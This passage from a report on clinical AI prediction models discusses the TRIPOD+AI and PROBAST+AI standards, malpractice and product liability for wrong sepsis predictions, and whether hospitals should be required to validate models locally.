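When the law does not require a test, a hospital often has to rely on published studies, which it can judge using two voluntary standards. One is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. It is a 27-item checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, including where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how they measured the model's calibration and its ability to rank patients. The checklist applies to both simple regression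 and neural networks.

A study can report everything on the list and still be badly designed. Readers can judge the design with PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under patients and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. Readers also judge whether the study's patients and purpose match their own. For example, a hospital considering the Berlin study of an American sepsis model would notice that the researchers had to change the definition of sepsis.

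Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model would have done poorly on the outcome questions in the original PROBAST, from 2019, which include whether the predictors were kept out of the definition of the outcome. A reviewer with a full description of the model could have spotted the overlap between antibiotic orders and the label years before Kamran and colleagues measured its effect.

Many journals ask for the TRIPOD checklist, but neither standard binds a vendor that keeps its results confidential, as Epic did with version 1. A hospital can write the TRIPOD+AI items into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends for ONC's 31 items.

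### Who is liable for a wrong prediction

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a fever. Her sepsis score stays low, the doctor sends her home, and she returns a day later with organ failure. Her lawyers could blame the doctor, the hospital or the vendor.

Under American malpractice law, a doctor is judged by whether a competent colleague would have done the same. A model's low score is a poor defence for skipping a blood test that the patient's symptoms called for. Dismissing a correct alert is a harder case, because the alert is on file and a jury will see it, even if most of the alerts the doctor received that month were false. The exemption in device law also assumes that doctors can judge a model's recommendations for themselves, but in experiments clinicians often failed to reject wrong ones.

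The hospital is usually responsible for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault for how it chose and maintained the model, since it set the cut-off and could have tested the model on its own patients. As more hospitals do such tests, it becomes easier to argue that a careful hospital would have done one. But a hospital that tests a model, finds it inaccurate and keeps using it has created evidence against itself, so a badly advised hospital might decide that it is safer not to test.

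Claims against the vendor face more obstacles. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it does, its maker can be liable without negligence. Contracts may also shift the cost to the hospital. FDA review does not usually protect the vendor, because most AI devices go through the lighter 510(k) pathway, where state-law claims can generally go ahead. The Supreme Court has blocked many such claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review.

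A new EU directive will make claims against vendors easier. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove one. The patient would still have to show that she was harmed, which for a missed diagnosis means showing that an alert would have led to earlier treatment and that earlier treatment would have helped.

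### Should local validation be compulsory?

The case for requiring hospitals to check their models starts from the fact that a model's accuracy in one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Only a local test can show how many alerts a cut-off will produce, or whether the live records contain the data the model needs. With HTI-5, the federal government is also dropping its general requirement that vendors oversee the models they supply. Nonalgorithmic concludes that a model will go unmonitored unless someone inside the hospital monitors it.

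Waiting for a model's failures to show up in use also works badly, because missed diagnoses are hard to trace to the model. The harm can last for years if no one is required to look for failures.

Opponents of mandatory checks can point to the burden on small hospitals. Independent hospitals are already far behind in ASTP's figures, and a strict rule might widen the gap. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases. If 3% of admissions involve sepsis, that takes about 12,300 admissions. A large hospital group would reach that number in a few months, but a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need about 12 years. A rule that required such precision would in practice ban the model from small hospitals, including those with the fewest specialists to notice sepsis without it.

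Supporters of lighter rules also argue that delaying a model's use can harm patients. Patients in Cleveland got antibiotics sooner with version 1 of the Epic model, but a regulator who looked only at its AUROC in Michigan might have kept it off the market. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

The Cleveland example is a better argument against a fixed accuracy requirement than against local testing. MetroHealth voluntarily did a silent run beforehand, as a validation rule would require, and that preparation may explain much of the good result.

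A rule could also require less of small hospitals without exempting them. They could run the model silently for a few weeks and count alerts and missing inputs, which requires no sepsis cases and would reveal a broken data feed or an unmanageable workload. To test accuracy, small hospitals could pool their cases with those of similar hospitals, or the rule could require the vendor to run the test for them. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support and shared tools to help hospitals with little money evaluate their models. Someone would have to pay for that, and a vendor that supplies the same model to hundreds of hospitals can spread the cost more easily than any one of them.
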